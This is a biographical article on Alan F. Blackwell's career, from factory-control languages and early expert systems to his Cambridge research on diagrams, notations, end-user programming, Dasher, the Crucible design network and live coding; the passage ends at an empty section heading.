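# Alan F. Blackwell: from engineering and early AI work to a Cambridge professorship in interdisciplinary design

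## Engineer and AI developer, 1982 to 1995

Alan F. Blackwell (born Wellington, New Zealand, 1962) is Professor of Interdisciplinary Design in the Department of Computer Science and Technology at the University of Cambridge. He worked in industry for twelve years, first on factory control in New Zealand and then on AI systems and software tools in Britain, before he began a PhD in Cambridge on metaphor in diagrams. He then did research on programming and became a lecturer in 2000. He and David Good founded Crucible, a Cambridge network for research in interdisciplinary design, and he later became a professor. MIT Press published his book *Moral Codes: Designing Alternatives to AI* in 2024.

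His field is human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. Much of his work concerns notations, which are systems of marks, such as code, diagrams or musical scores, that people use to express and change structured information. In a visual programming language, people build programs partly from diagrams instead of from text alone. Burnett (1999), in *Visual Programming*, gives a more exact definition, in which more than one dimension has to carry meaning. Putting one box inside another, for example, can change what the program does. End-user programming is programming by people who are not professional programmers, for their own work, as when an accountant writes spreadsheet formulas. An expert system is a program that draws conclusions from rules or knowledge that people have written down. Hartnell (1985), in a popular handbook of the time, stressed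 that such a program holds human expertise in a form meant for non-experts.

### Factory control and the first visual language

Blackwell trained as an electrical engineer. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists an honours degree in engineering from Auckland University in 1982, the New Zealand professional engineering examination in 1988, which he equates with chartered status in Britain, and a master's degree in computer science from Victoria University of Wellington in 1989. The University of Cambridge's page *Alan Blackwell* adds that he studied comparative religion at Massey University. According to another University of Cambridge biography, he began designing programming languages in 1983 and researching AI in 1985. He was already working full-time by then, and took the master's degree and the professional examination alongside his job.

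Blackwell worked from 1983 to 1989 at Progeni Systems, which he remembers as the largest software company in New Zealand in the 1980s. As senior engineer in its Control Systems division, he led teams that automated laboratories and factories. He specialised in interfaces for industrial workers who had never used a computer. Some of these interfaces were programming languages for controlling an experiment or a factory, and they combined physical parts with parts on a screen. He also built the underlying software for early PC-class machines: networking protocols, debugging tools and a real-time executive, the core program that decides which task runs next. A worker who sets up a control sequence in such a language is an end-user programmer, so Blackwell was working on end-user programming in his first job, well before he had a theory of it.

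Blackwell developed his first visual programming language in 1983. In the biography for a keynote on language design, Blackwell (2016) writes that it specified the control of a cement batching plant in Wellington, and he calls the language an antecedent of Statecharts, the computer scientist David Harel's diagram language. This is his own claim, and the dates should be treated with caution.

Statecharts extend the ordinary state diagram, which has a box for each state a system can be in and an arrow for each change between states. An ordinary diagram of ten components that can each be on or off needs 1,024 (2¹⁰) boxes, one for each combination. Harel's language needs only twenty, because a dashed line can divide a box into parts that are active at the same time. Boxes can also sit inside other boxes, so that a single arrow from the outer box applies to every state within it.

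*Statecharts in the Making* traces the idea to Harel's consulting work for Israel Aircraft Industries, which began after a meeting in late 1982. He first described the behaviour of a fighter aircraft's electronics in structured text, with sketches in the margin to explain it. The engineers argued over the sketches and ignored the text, so he gave the sketches an exact mathematical meaning and made them the specification. By late 1983, a visiting pilot who had never seen a state diagram could find an error in one after studying it on the blackboard for a couple of minutes. The publisher's record of *Statecharts in the making* (2009) dates the original paper to 1987. Blackwell's language therefore came before Harel's publication but in roughly the same months as his invention, and Harel's account contains no link to Wellington. Blackwell mentions his language only briefly and doesn't say whether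 it had nested boxes or parallel parts. "Antecedent" is best read as meaning that he reached a similar idea independently and early.

### A path planner without measurements

For his master's research, Blackwell first proposed a robot that would learn about fasteners by taking real mechanical devices apart, a much larger project than the one he eventually built. Even leaving out vision and manipulation, he listed almost 100 research areas that needed substantial progress before anyone could start, as he recalls in the thesis section *Advantages of Qualitative Reasoning to Robotics*. He attributed much of the difficulty to representation, because robot planners of the time worked from exact three-dimensional geometry, which was the wrong description for the task.

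Blackwell turned to qualitative reasoning, which is automated reasoning with relations such as "larger" or "touching" instead of exact measurements. He submitted his thesis, *Spatial Reasoning for Robots*, to Victoria University in October 1988. Peter Andreae supervised it, and Progeni provided office facilities and long periods of study leave. Blackwell's journal article *Spatial Reasoning with a Qualitative Representation* (1989) followed five months later. It gives the practical motive for the work, which was that robots were physically versatile, but their motion had to be reprogrammed in detail, at great expense, for each new task.

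Qualitative physics was already a field. Johan de Kleer's program NEWTON could predict the motion of a block on a roller coaster from whether each stretch of track sloped up, sloped down or was level. But systems for moving machinery usually did the geometry numerically first, then reasoned qualitatively about a simplified network of contacts and influences. Blackwell wanted the geometry itself to be qualitative.

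His first attempt described a shape as a hierarchy of parts, each with its own axis, and gave sizes and positions relative to those axes. Put into English, such a description sounded like something a person would say. It worked for a program that calculated how one object could slide along others, but it made parts of different objects hard to compare, and many of the axes were irrelevant to the problem. Because objects meet at their boundaries, his second attempt described only the boundaries.

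In that version, a shape is a circular list of alternating segments and junctions. A segment is a straight line, a convex or concave curve, or a wiggle. A junction is the corner between two segments, and it is either convex or concave, and either acute, right-angled or obtuse. The list can hold more than one level of detail. A corner that counts as a right angle at the coarse level may be a tight curve at the fine level, and the program uses whichever level the task needs.

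The program also represents distances without numbers. It keeps a partial ordering in which each length is linked to lengths known to be larger and smaller, and equal lengths share an entry. If *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, then *a* < *c*, but the program cannot rank two lengths if no chain of links joins them. To add the spaces between objects to this ordering, a procedure expands all the boundaries at an equal rate until they meet. Each meeting point marks a pair of neighbouring boundary elements, and the order of these meetings gives the order of the distances. Contact ranks as the smallest possible distance.

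With this description the program could solve a simple version of the piano mover's problem from robotics, in which an object among obstacles has to reach open space. The program looks for gaps between the obstacles, tests whether the object fits through each, and describes a motion. The fit test compares the narrowest extent of the gap with the width of the object in the direction of travel. That width often runs from corner to corner and is not recorded, so the program adds a "synthetic" distance to the ordering and narrows down its position by inference.

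Blackwell's worked example has three gaps:

- Straight ahead, the object's width is the sum of two of its segments, S6 and S8. That sum is not smaller than the gap, so the object does not fit.
- Forward and to the left, the width is the length of segment S7. This gap is too narrow as well.
- Forward and to the right, the width is again S7, but here it is smaller than the gap, and the program concludes that the object "may fit".

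The answer includes "may" because the object still has to reach the gap. The program then describes a path in two moves. The object moves forward and to the right until one named corner touches another. A further corner then blocks it, and it moves forward and to the left to a second point of contact. The answer contains no coordinates or angles in degrees.

The method's economy brought some serious limitations. It handled only two dimensions and ignored forces such as gravity. It also left out rotation, so it would reject a gap that a real piano mover could manage by turning the piano. Blackwell conceded that established geometric methods were more powerful in many situations, because a robot arm needs exact positions, which his program could not supply. He proposed using qualitative reasoning to choose the strategy and stored numerical routines to carry it out.

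Blackwell claimed that, in return, the planner could work with missing data and sometimes even with wrong data. It could detect when it had too little information and request more, then add new facts to the ordering without rebuilding the scene. When it could not reach a firm conclusion, it could still rank the possible paths by likelihood. These abilities follow fairly naturally from the design, but Blackwell did not work through a scene with missing or false data. His statement that the programs performed comparably to people on simple tasks rests on his own judgement, not on an experiment. When he put the article on the web in 1996, he added a note that it seemed dated and that he no longer agreed with everything in it. He did not list the points he had given up, but he still thought some of its ideas were relevant to his newer interest in spatial representations.

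### Advice for train drivers

In 1989 Blackwell moved to Cambridge Consultants, a research and development company owned by the American consultancy Arthur D. Little, where he was a senior engineer and project manager until 1992. He designed security protocols for a smartcard cash system that British Gas later used in domestic gas meters, and he advised on AI research into scheduling and into distributed agents for real-time control.

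The project that matters most for Blackwell's later standing as a critic of AI was an expert system for the London Underground. According to his CV, he led four engineers in the company's Artificial Intelligence Group in developing a high-speed diagnostic system to advise train drivers in emergencies. The system had to infer a likely fault from its symptoms fast enough for a driver to act on the advice. In the 2016 biography, Blackwell also mentions a real-time expert systems language used to implement the emergency systems, which were carried on Central and Jubilee line trains.

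A Tech Monitor report confirms much of the setting, though not the train-cab system itself. It describes an open day at which Cambridge Consultants showed MUSE, its own toolkit for real-time expert systems. The company had first made MUSE for the Royal Aircraft Establishment, which wanted expert systems that could run aboard a helicopter. Engineers developed a program on a workstation and then loaded it onto a small stand-alone computer. A train-cab system would need much the same arrangement, and the company plainly had the means to build one. It is not clear from either text whether the language Blackwell had in mind was MUSE or something related to it.

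The dates also fit, since Rail Engineer reported that London Underground ordered a new Central line fleet in 1989 and brought it into service from 1993. These trains had far more electronics than their predecessors. If Blackwell's system went into that fleet, he had left the company before the trains carried passengers.

Cambridge Consultants continued to work for the Underground, and at least one of its later products is easy to mistake for Blackwell's. CAD CAM Information's *Keeping London Underground trains on tracks* describes the company's Train Data System for the Central line, which collected readings from about two hundred sensors on each two-car unit soon after a train had parked, day or night. The system helped maintenance staff plan repairs and did not advise drivers. Railway Gazette reported that the company also drew on its Underground experience for software that suggested recovery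 strategies to the controllers of a metro line.

The evidence for the driver-advice system is Blackwell's own word, given in two accounts more than ten years apart and consistent with what others have written about the company and the trains. Whether the system is still in use is harder to establish. He wrote in 2016 that the systems "now run" on both lines. The same biography appears with his 2024 conference contributions on Researchr, but because the text was reused, it is weak evidence that they were still running then. London Underground has begun to replace the train management system on the Central line fleet, in a programme due to finish in 2027, and Rail Engineer's report on the work does not mention an expert system for drivers.

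### Hitachi and an unanswered question

Blackwell's last industrial post was at the Advanced Software Centre of Hitachi Europe, an offshoot of the company's 6,000-person software development centre in Japan. From 1992 to 1995 he led ten developers who designed tools for object-oriented software development, which builds programs from self-contained components. He took one product, ObjectReuser, from concept through market research and development to release and sales. He also worked on a multimedia hypertext architecture and wrote its first browser.

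Blackwell describes the tools he worked on in this job as software development tools in his CV, but in his 2016 biography he describes himself as design lead for "novel end-user programming languages", which would mean the users were not professional programmers. Both may be true of a varied job, but the later description is closer to the research he was known for by then.

Blackwell presents a keynote he gave in 1995 at the EXE Developer Show in London as the turning point. His CV gives its title as "The future of software components", but in 2016 he remembered it as his first keynote on programming language design. He had designed languages for factory workers and engineers for twelve years. He writes that after the keynote he realised that he had no scientific explanation for why people find some programming languages easier to use than others, and he gives this as his reason for starting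 a PhD. He kept a link with industry, since Hitachi shared the cost of the PhD with the Medical Research Council.

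## The PhD on metaphor and the research on programming that followed

By 1995 the computer industry believed that graphical software is easy to use because pictures on a screen work as metaphors. People know what to do with a paper folder, so they can guess what to do with a folder on the screen. By the same reasoning, a beginner who sees data running through pipes can understand a program as plumbing. In *Metaphor in Diagrams*, Blackwell (1998) quotes seven textbooks that recommended metaphor to designers, as well as the official guidelines of Apple and Microsoft. He traces much of the belief to the computer scientist David Canfield Smith, whose 1977 Pygmalion system was among the first graphical interfaces and visual programming languages. Smith held that images are metaphors for concepts, and his later work on the Xerox Star computer spread the idea.

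Blackwell did the work for his PhD in psychology between 1995 and 1998 at the Applied Psychology Unit, a Medical Research Council laboratory in Cambridge. In his acknowledgements he calls himself a stranger in the laboratory. His supervisor was Thomas Green, who had studied programming notations for more than 20 years. Researchers had compared whole interfaces with and without metaphors, often with disappointing results, but such interfaces also differ in many other ways. Blackwell set out to vary the metaphor and keep the rest of the diagram the same. He submitted the thesis in September 1998 and received the degree in 1999.

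### Three surveys

Blackwell began by studying what people believed about visual programming. For *Metacognitive Theories of Visual Programming* (1996), he reviewed about 140 publications on visual languages and found 41 that made substantial claims about how programmers think. He sorted their 212 statements into 12 categories. The most common claim, made by 19 authors, was that pictures are natural or intuitive. Another 16 said in general terms that visual programming was friendlier, more reliable or more pleasant, an attitude that Green and two colleagues had named "superlativism". Some authors argued that the brain handles pictures faster because it processes them in parallel. Blackwell replied that the brain always works in parallel, but he accepted that a diagram can show relationships that are hard to see in text. In 2017 the paper won a 20-year award as the most influential of its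 time, and he gave an invited talk on it at the IEEE's visual languages conference.

Working programmers were less enthusiastic. *Metacognition among Diagram Users*, a chapter of the thesis (Blackwell, 1998), describes a survey he carried out in June 1995 at the London trade show where he gave his keynote. He handed out 506 questionnaires and got 88 back, nearly all from professionals. On six-point scales, respondents rated graphical languages 0.77 points easier to use than text but 1.48 points less powerful. Some feared that such languages would make them redundant. No respondent said that visual programs resemble the real world, which is the main argument for metaphor. The sample was weak because fewer than one in five people replied, and a quarter of those who did named Visual Basic or something similar as the graphical language they knew, although the form had explicitly excluded it.

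For the third survey, Blackwell and K. N. Whitley questioned 227 users of LabVIEW, a commercial language in which data travels along "wires" between boxes. Their last question was how the graphical language affected the "brain-work" of programming. Petre and Blackwell report in *Mental Imagery in Program Design and Visual Programming* (1999) that only 63 of the users (28%) mentioned mental representations. Users often praised or criticised practical features of the notation instead.

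Marian Petre, who studies expert programmers, also interviewed ten of them as they designed programs, such as one that plays noughts and crosses. When they seemed lost in thought, she asked questions such as "What colour is it?" They willingly described the images in their heads, though some struggled to find the words. The interviews are evidence that some experts think in images, but they don't show how many do, because Petre and Blackwell deliberately relied on people who were good at reporting their own thinking.

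### Cogs and rock pools

Blackwell then ran nine experiments. For the first, he made two versions of a visual language from paper cut-outs. In one version, plain lines joined abstract symbols. In the other, balls rolled along tracks through comic machines, and a device for weighing a ball represented a comparison of two numbers. Eight people who had never programmed and four who had worked as programmers used the cut-outs to read and write programs for checking bank statements.

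The beginners took 54 minutes on average with the machines and 60 without them, while the programmers took 35. A gap this large between the two groups of beginners would appear in 59% of such experiments even if the machines had no effect. Nobody who used the machines mentioned the metaphor while thinking aloud. Blackwell suspected that the beginners had ignored the pictures, so in experiment 2 he put the metaphor into words.

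This time he had sixteen participants, eight with no programming experience and eight programmers from Hitachi. Each learned four diagrams that expressed computing concepts in everyday settings. In one, about a washing machine, a circle stood for a process such as filling or spinning. A line with a star at its end started a process, and a line with an arc at its end stopped one. A systematic metaphor described the circles as cogs, the star as a starting cog and the arc as a brake shoe. A nonsense metaphor described the circles as rock pools and the stars as starfish, which did not explain how the parts worked together. Each participant read systematic metaphors for two of the diagrams and nonsense ones for the other two, then answered questions and filled in missing symbols and labels.

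The programmers were significantly more accurate overall. On the drawing task they averaged 65%, against 34% for the beginners. Accuracy was lower with the nonsense metaphors. The drop looked larger for the beginners, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In the drawing task, the beginners did no better with cogs than with rock pools.

Everyone in experiment 2 had a metaphor, so in experiment 7 Blackwell added diagrams with none. Twelve volunteers learned six diagrams each. They scored 47.4 on average with a systematic metaphor, 46.2 with a nonsense metaphor and 51.8 with no metaphor, differences well within the range expected by chance. The design was somewhat biased against the systematic metaphors. Two volunteers whose first diagram came with a nonsense metaphor told him that they had then stopped reading the metaphors altogether. In experiment 2 he had avoided this problem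 by always starting with a systematic metaphor.

Experiments 3 to 6 concerned the related belief that people plan diagrams as mental pictures. In experiment 3, Blackwell asked 24 people who had never programmed to draw how devices such as a motorbike or a pocket calculator work inside. Half built their diagrams from plain shapes and half from photographs of machine parts. While they planned, they followed a moving circle, watched flickering squares or looked at a blank screen. If people plan in pictures, a task that occupies visual memory should interfere with their planning.

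Blackwell found little sign of mental imagery. The photographs did seem to hinder people in explaining abstract devices, but most of this effect came from the calculator. People used an average of 13.0 parts to explain it with shapes and 7.8 with photographs. The effect disappeared when he repeated the experiment with other devices. Asking people for more detail changed their diagrams far more than changing the symbols did.

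### Metaphor as a memory aid

In experiment 8, eight volunteers learned sets of symbols, some with a metaphor and some without. The supplied metaphors made no significant difference overall. But participants said afterwards that they had invented their own metaphors for nine of the sixteen diagrams that came without one. One participant remembered a symbol for a gold nugget as a coffee bean.

In Experiment 9, Blackwell followed this up with 24 volunteers and four diagrams, each with six symbols. A stock-market chart, for example, had symbols for shares that would rise, fall or swing up and down. He drew each symbol either as a simple shape or as a small realistic picture. The pictures for the stock-market chart showed playground equipment, with a climbing frame for a rising share and a slide for a falling one. He also varied whether the text explained the metaphor. Each participant saw all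 four combinations of symbol style and text, one for each diagram, then solved problems with the diagrams and wrote down what the symbols meant.

The pictures clearly improved memory for the symbols, while the written explanation had no significant effect. When there was no explanation, participants reported making up their own metaphor for 20 of the 24 diagrams with pictures, but for only 9 of the 24 with shapes. One person remembered the grid for a rising share as a prison gate that locks in profits, and another as "a grate time to buy".

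Blackwell concluded that metaphor in diagrams mainly aids memory, and that it works best when people make up their own. Its benefits were small compared with those of programming experience. The memory result is the strongest in the thesis. Contrary to his prediction, pictures also helped people solve problems, though much less than they helped memory. However, he never assigned anyone to invent a metaphor. He varied the pictures and asked about metaphors afterwards, so the pictures may have helped memory directly. His abstract describes the benefit as greatest for self-made metaphors, but one passage of his conclusions calls it "equally great" for those and for supplied ones, which is the weaker and safer claim.

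### Limits of the experiments

Almost all the sessions lasted less than an hour and the longest took two, which is too little time to learn a real programming language. Blackwell admitted that the tasks were almost trivially simple. He could therefore rule out the large, immediate benefits that others had claimed for metaphor, but not benefits that take longer to appear. The groups were also small. Experiment 1 had four beginners in each group, so it could easily have missed a real saving of six minutes.

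Blackwell suggested that graphical interfaces succeeded because of direct manipulation rather than the desktop metaphor. In direct manipulation, objects stay where the user puts them and the screen shows what the user can do next. The first commercial systems with a desktop metaphor were also the first with direct manipulation, so people could easily have credited the metaphor by mistake. He had heard that many users never noticed the metaphor and took "Windows" for an arbitrary trade name. His explanation is plausible, but he did not test it.

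Blackwell notes in his thesis that other HCI researchers were often sceptical of the findings. But according to his CV, the work won the award for best presentation at the 1999 IEEE visual languages conference in Tokyo.

The thesis also left open why nearly everyone in the field had accepted metaphor on so little evidence. On the thesis's web page, Blackwell directs readers to his 2006 paper "The reification of metaphor as a design tool" for the philosophical and practical issues he had not resolved (to reify an idea is to treat it as a thing). In that paper, he moved from asking whether metaphor works to asking how a research community came to rely on it. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his work, he describes the paper as a history of early HCI research and its later development, written from the viewpoint of the social study of science.

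### Cognitive dimensions of notations

In the thesis, Blackwell advised designers to pay less attention to metaphor and more to the structure of the notation. Green had already developed a vocabulary, the cognitive dimensions of notations, for describing what a notation makes easy or hard to do.

One of its terms is *hidden dependencies*, meaning links the reader cannot see between parts of a notation. In a spreadsheet, a formula lists the cells it uses, but an ordinary cell does not show which formulas use it. Someone who changes a number may therefore change a total on another sheet without noticing. Diagrams can show these links as lines, but Blackwell pointed out that a flat page has room for only some of the relationships in a complex system, and that once the designer hides part of the system inside a box, a diagram is no better than text.

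Another term is *viscosity*, or resistance to change, which comes in two forms. A notation has repetition viscosity if one change of mind requires many edits, as when a programmer has to rename the same item in forty places by hand. It has knock-on viscosity if one edit makes others necessary. Someone who adds a box to the middle of a crowded diagram may have to move its neighbours and redraw their lines. High viscosity matters little to someone who only reads the notation but a great deal to someone still working out a design. The dimensions therefore give no overall score, and a designer has to know what people will do with the notation.

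Green devised the vocabulary and had applied it to visual languages with Petre before Blackwell finished his PhD. Blackwell extended it and applied it more widely. He lists a 1998 tutorial with Green that included interactive examples of how improving one dimension can worsen another. In 2000 the two produced a questionnaire that let users assess a system themselves, and with D. J. E. Nunn they applied the dimensions to musical notation. In 2001 fourteen authors, including Green and Petre, updated the framework with new dimensions and activities. Blackwell later extended it to programming with physical objects, and in 2006 he edited a special journal issue on the dimensions.

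### Attention investment

Cognitive dimensions describe a notation, but they do not explain why someone who could write a program decides not to. Blackwell and Green took up this problem in a 1999 working paper, and in 2002 Blackwell published his attention investment model. It treats programming as investing attention now in the hope of saving attention later. In deciding whether to program, a person considers the effort of doing the job by hand, the effort of writing a program, the saving if the program works and the risk that it won't.

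An invented example shows the arithmetic. An office worker has 200 files to rename, and each takes 10 seconds by hand, so the whole job takes 2,000 seconds. A script would take 600 seconds to write and has a 30% chance of failing, in which case the worker has to do everything by hand after all. The expected cost of trying the script is

600 + 0.3 × 2,000 = 1,200 seconds.

That is 800 seconds less than the manual method, so the script is worth trying. It no longer saves time once the chance of failure reaches 70%, because 600 + 0.7 × 2,000 = 2,000. With the original 30% risk, it saves time only if there are at least 86 files.

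People have to decide without knowing the true risk, so they rely on their own estimate. A worker who puts the chance of failure at 80% expects to spend 2,200 seconds if they try the script, and sensibly carries on by hand. On this account, people who avoid programming may be making a reasonable choice, and a designer can make programming more worthwhile by making a program quicker to write or less likely to go wrong. The example leaves out some risks and benefits, such as that a faulty script might damage the files or a good one might be useful again next month.

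In a second 2002 paper, Blackwell and Margaret Burnett of Oregon State University applied the model to end-user programming. The two also worked with Simon Peyton Jones of Microsoft Research on a proposal to let people define their own functions in Excel. To test it cheaply, they recruited expert users for a study, and Blackwell recalls that a few bottles of champagne were almost the only expense. They named the method "champagne prototyping". With Jennifer Rode and Eleanor Toye, Blackwell also used attention investment to study how people program home devices such as DVD recorders.

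End-user programmers rarely have training in testing or debugging, yet errors in their programs can be as serious as anyone else's. Blackwell and Burnett belonged to EUSES, a research consortium on this problem, and wrote *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* with twelve others. Blackwell describes the survey, published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2011, as a major output of the consortium.

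### Dasher

Blackwell also worked on Dasher, a program for entering text without a keyboard. The physicist David MacKay had the idea in 1997 and created the program with David Ward in Cambridge's physics department. Blackwell co-wrote the two main papers about its design and evaluation with them.

The user steers through a display of letters with a mouse, a stylus or the eyes. The display keeps zooming in on the point where the user is looking or pointing, and each letter contains a further set of letters that might come next. Ace Centre's *The longer explanation* describes how a language model estimates how likely each letter is to follow the text so far, and more likely letters get more space.

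Suppose the user has written "th" and the model gives "e" a probability of one half and "z" a probability of one in a thousand. The "e" then fills half of the height, and the user only has to double the magnification to enter it. The "z" needs a magnification of 1,000, or about ten doublings. The user can still write any string of letters, but unlikely ones take longer. MacKay took the principle from arithmetic coding, a text compression method that gives each possible string a share of the number line equal to its probability. Dasher runs the method in reverse. The user's movements pick a point on the line, and the program turns it into text.

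Ward, Blackwell and MacKay (2000) reported writing speeds of up to 34 words per minute with Dasher, compared with 40 to 60 for ordinary ten-finger typing. In the longer journal version, Ward, Blackwell and MacKay (2002) found that beginners reached about 20 words per minute after an hour's practice at taking dictation. Dasher was slower than a full keyboard, so it was mainly used on small devices and by people who could not type. With an eye-tracker, beginners wrote about 15 words per minute after an hour, and experts about 25.

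## Crucible and the professorship in interdisciplinary design

Blackwell joined Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, now the Department of Computer Science and Technology, as a senior research associate in 1998. In 2000 he became a lecturer and a Fellow of Darwin College. By July 2008 he was Reader in Interdisciplinary Design, a rank just below professor, and he later became Professor of Interdisciplinary Design. He warns prospective students in *Advice on applying to work with Alan Blackwell* that Cambridge has no degree programme in the subject.

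A University of Cambridge committee page lists him as chair of his department's ethics committee from October 2021. He has also sat on the council of the Cambridge Philosophical Society and co-directs Cambridge Global Challenges, a research centre on poverty and development. He expected to be on sabbatical in 2026/27.

### A network without a department

At Cambridge Consultants, where Blackwell had worked on expert systems, each engineer belonged to a group with a shared speciality, but clients dealt with project teams drawn from several groups. Blackwell (2008), in *Design Research and Academic Disciplines*, explains that he wanted to organise university research in the same way. In 2001 he and David Good, a colleague in social and political science, founded Crucible for this purpose. (The biographical note printed with the same text gives the year as 2000.)

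Some of the network's habits predated it. Blackwell and Good (2026), in *Crucible Network for Research in Interdisciplinary Design*, mention two earlier discussion groups, one on diagrams and one on digital music. Several members of the music group worked in university departments, but the group deliberately met on neutral premises outside them.

Crucible asked for no direct funding and never claimed to be a department. It did not compete for offices or staff, and it left the benefits of each project to the people and disciplines involved. Blackwell believed these precautions had saved it from direct opposition. PhD students applied to an ordinary department, then put together their own programme, usually with one Crucible member as their main guide and others as collaborators or joint supervisors. Chris Nash, for example, asked what it would mean to be a virtuoso at using a computer. He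 built a music-editing tool that collected data on the composers who used it over two years, and worked on the project with Blackwell and with Ian Cross of the Centre for Music and Science.

In 2008 Blackwell said the network had about 100 members and 50 to 60 funded projects, with millions of pounds in research grants. His later advice page gives the membership as about 100 Cambridge academics and several hundred others. The 2026 archive lists 196 collaborations, but that figure is a poor measure of what Crucible itself achieved because it includes undergraduate assignments, commercial consultancy and Dasher, which is older than the network. Blackwell and Good say they do not claim credit for most of the projects. They have also toned down the claim, once made on Crucible's website, that it was the largest organisation in the world for collaboration between technologists and researchers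 in the arts, humanities and social sciences. The wording in the archive is now "one of the largest".

Crucible's lack of a department made some things impossible. Blackwell designed a first-year course for computer science students called "Design, Theory and Society", with studio work and seminars instead of formal lectures. Cambridge advertised it in its 2007 prospectus, but the Computer Laboratory's teaching committee withdrew it before any students enrolled. The teachers were scattered across the network, and the Laboratory could not guarantee that the course would continue. Crucible also led a bid to host a national research hub on digital culture, with Blackwell as its nominated director. The bid reached the shortlist in 2009, but the funders decided not to have a hub on that subject.

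Blackwell now writes about Crucible in the past tense. He coordinated it "for some years" with Good and the design researcher Nathan Crilly. He writes that since Crucible's main period of activity, most public money for PhDs has gone to Centres for Doctoral Training, each with a set practical purpose. He thinks these centres could benefit from Crucible's approach, though they leave less room for critical or creative work with no immediate commercial use. In September 2025 the university closed the service that hosted the network's wiki, and the following August Blackwell and Good published the wiki's project pages as a technical report.

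### "Undisciplined" research

Blackwell gave a full defence of this way of working in his 2008 address to the Design Research Society, "On Being Undisciplined". He described an academic discipline as depending on agreement about which problems belong to it, which methods to use and what counts as an answer. Design problems are seldom so clearly defined. He illustrated the conflict with a parable from Donald Schön, who wrote about how professionals think. A researcher climbs out of a swamp of practical detail to a mountaintop, where the problem looks simple enough to solve. He calls the answer down, but the people in the swamp are not very interested, and he has become a professor and does not want to go back.

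Blackwell used the parable to argue against the policy of "knowledge transfer", which assumes that academic research leads to products. Even in Cambridge, whose thousands of technology companies make it look like the best evidence for the policy, ARM and CSR came out of existing companies. ARM, whose processors run most mobile phones, came out of the computer company Acorn. CSR, a Bluetooth company, came out of Cambridge Consultants, where few of Blackwell's colleagues had been Cambridge students. Companies with close links to university research tended to sell tools to other specialists, not products to the public.

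These examples count against the idea that research simply moves from the laboratory into products for sale. Blackwell went further and said there was no evidence at all that the best academic research produces economic benefit, but a handful of company histories cannot establish that. Some of his examples also suggest that universities help by supplying people. Recent graduates founded Cambridge Consultants, and one of Acorn's founders had studied technology at Cambridge. Blackwell has served as a non-executive director of Cambridge Enterprise, the university's commercialisation company.

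Blackwell had a stronger case when he criticised a report for the body that funded English universities. The report analysed citations and found that interdisciplinary research suffered no disadvantage. He objected that it covered only science, technology and engineering, so it missed any work that joined those fields to the arts or social sciences. It even counted citations between statistics journals and engineering statistics journals as interdisciplinary.

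Blackwell acknowledged the drawbacks of undisciplined research. Applied collaborations could damage the careers of academics who might have earned more status from "pure" work. Crucible's own research, he admitted, seldom met the standards of rigour of a single discipline. It also got little recognition in Cambridge, because its grants and results were spread over many departments and never counted together. He had just received his readership, and remarked that his own lack of discipline had "not yet been severely punished".

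### Dancers, designers and innovators

According to Blackwell, every Crucible project included some study of the collaboration itself, often by a social scientist who joined the team only for that purpose. These observers sometimes surprised funders, who did not always welcome being asked about their own motives.

Choreography and Cognition, a project with the dance company Random Dance, brought together two choreographers, ten dancers, six psychologists and neuroscientists, a film-maker and an anthropologist to study the thinking behind movement and choreography. Arts Council England and the Arts and Humanities Research Council funded it through a programme of art and science fellowships. The anthropologist, James Leach, coordinated workshops in Cambridge where participants from across the programme compared their experiences. Random Dance used some of the work in its production *AtaXia*,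 and members of the network later helped the company develop the Choreographic Language Agent, a software tool for choreographers. Although a stage production does not test a theory about the mind, the project therefore produced something that both the artists and the researchers could use.

In Across Design, a team led by Claudia Eckert brought together 20 senior designers from fields including fashion, aircraft and medical devices. The designers described their working experience in workshops, and the researchers compared the accounts. Blackwell reported that some ways of working came from the materials or tools of a particular trade, but that on the whole a common kind of "design thinking" was valuable in many trades. He later used the workshop method in other projects.

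The UK innovation agency NESTA then funded Blackwell to lead a study of interdisciplinary teams. Blackwell and Good stated its starting question: many influential people believe that interdisciplinary work leads to innovation, "but on what evidence?" The team asked people with a national reputation for such work to reflect on their experience. Contributors to its workshops included the computer scientist Tom Rodden, the physicist Jeremy Baumberg and Geoffrey Lloyd, a historian of ancient science.

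Blackwell described the project's early findings in 2008, before its reports of 2009 and 2010. The leaders of successful teams resisted convention and had a strong vision, but also acted as mentors to their colleagues. They needed freedom to follow up chance discoveries more than they needed targets. Blackwell thought that the one personal discipline worth rewarding was staying curious, and that organisations found this hard because new ways of thinking take years to develop.

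This method works well for learning how successful people understand their work, and it can reveal conditions that a citation count would miss. But it can't answer the project's original question, whether interdisciplinary teams innovate more, because the team chose people who had already succeeded. Leaders of failed projects may have been just as curious and unconventional. To answer that question, researchers would need to compare interdisciplinary teams with ordinary ones and include the failures.

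### Programming as performance

Blackwell has played in orchestras for 40 years, and much of his work on notation since 2000 has involved music. In live coding, a musician writes and changes a program on stage while it produces the sound, usually in view of the audience. The programmer Sam Aaron developed new tools for this in a Crucible project called Improcess. The project brought together Anglia Ruskin University, two Cambridge research groups and some Microsoft researchers who took part in a private capacity. They negotiated their collaboration with a template agreement that Leach and two colleagues had written for research across cultures, reasoning that musicians and computer scientists also belong to different cultures. Blackwell and Good call the results "extremely successful" but add that the template may not be the only reason.

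Aaron then led the development of Sonic Pi, which teaches programming through music on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer designed in Cambridge. The Raspberry Pi Foundation funded the work, and the team tested a first series of lessons with a school in a low-income part of East London. Children write short programs that define notes and rhythms, and immediately hear the effect of a change.

A follow-up called Defining Pi tested Sonic Pi on adults. With the Wysing Arts Centre, the team invited 10 to 12 artists to an introductory session and planned to commission five of them. They used invitations because an open call would have attracted mainly artists who already liked technology. Aaron extended Sonic Pi to control the Raspberry Pi's new camera. The artists had a one-day workshop, a half-day session two weeks later and about six weeks in total to make their work. The team gave them little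 other technical help so that they would have to rely on online forums, and accepted in advance that some might not finish. The project was a good way to learn what artists wanted from the software. With only five artists, and support available to anyone in serious difficulty, it could not show how easily artists in general would learn to program.

Blackwell and Aaron have also performed as The Humming Wires, live-coding the video game Minecraft at an algorave, a dance event with music made from code. Blackwell wrote *Live Coding: A User's Manual* with Emma Cocker, Geoff Cox, Thor Magnusson and Alex McLean. The book took eight years, and MIT Press published it in 2022. Cecily Morrison and colleagues at Microsoft Research, working with Blackwell, drew on Sonic Pi for Torino, a programming language made of physical objects that children with visual disabilities can use alongside their classmates.

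### AI in Africa and the Pacific

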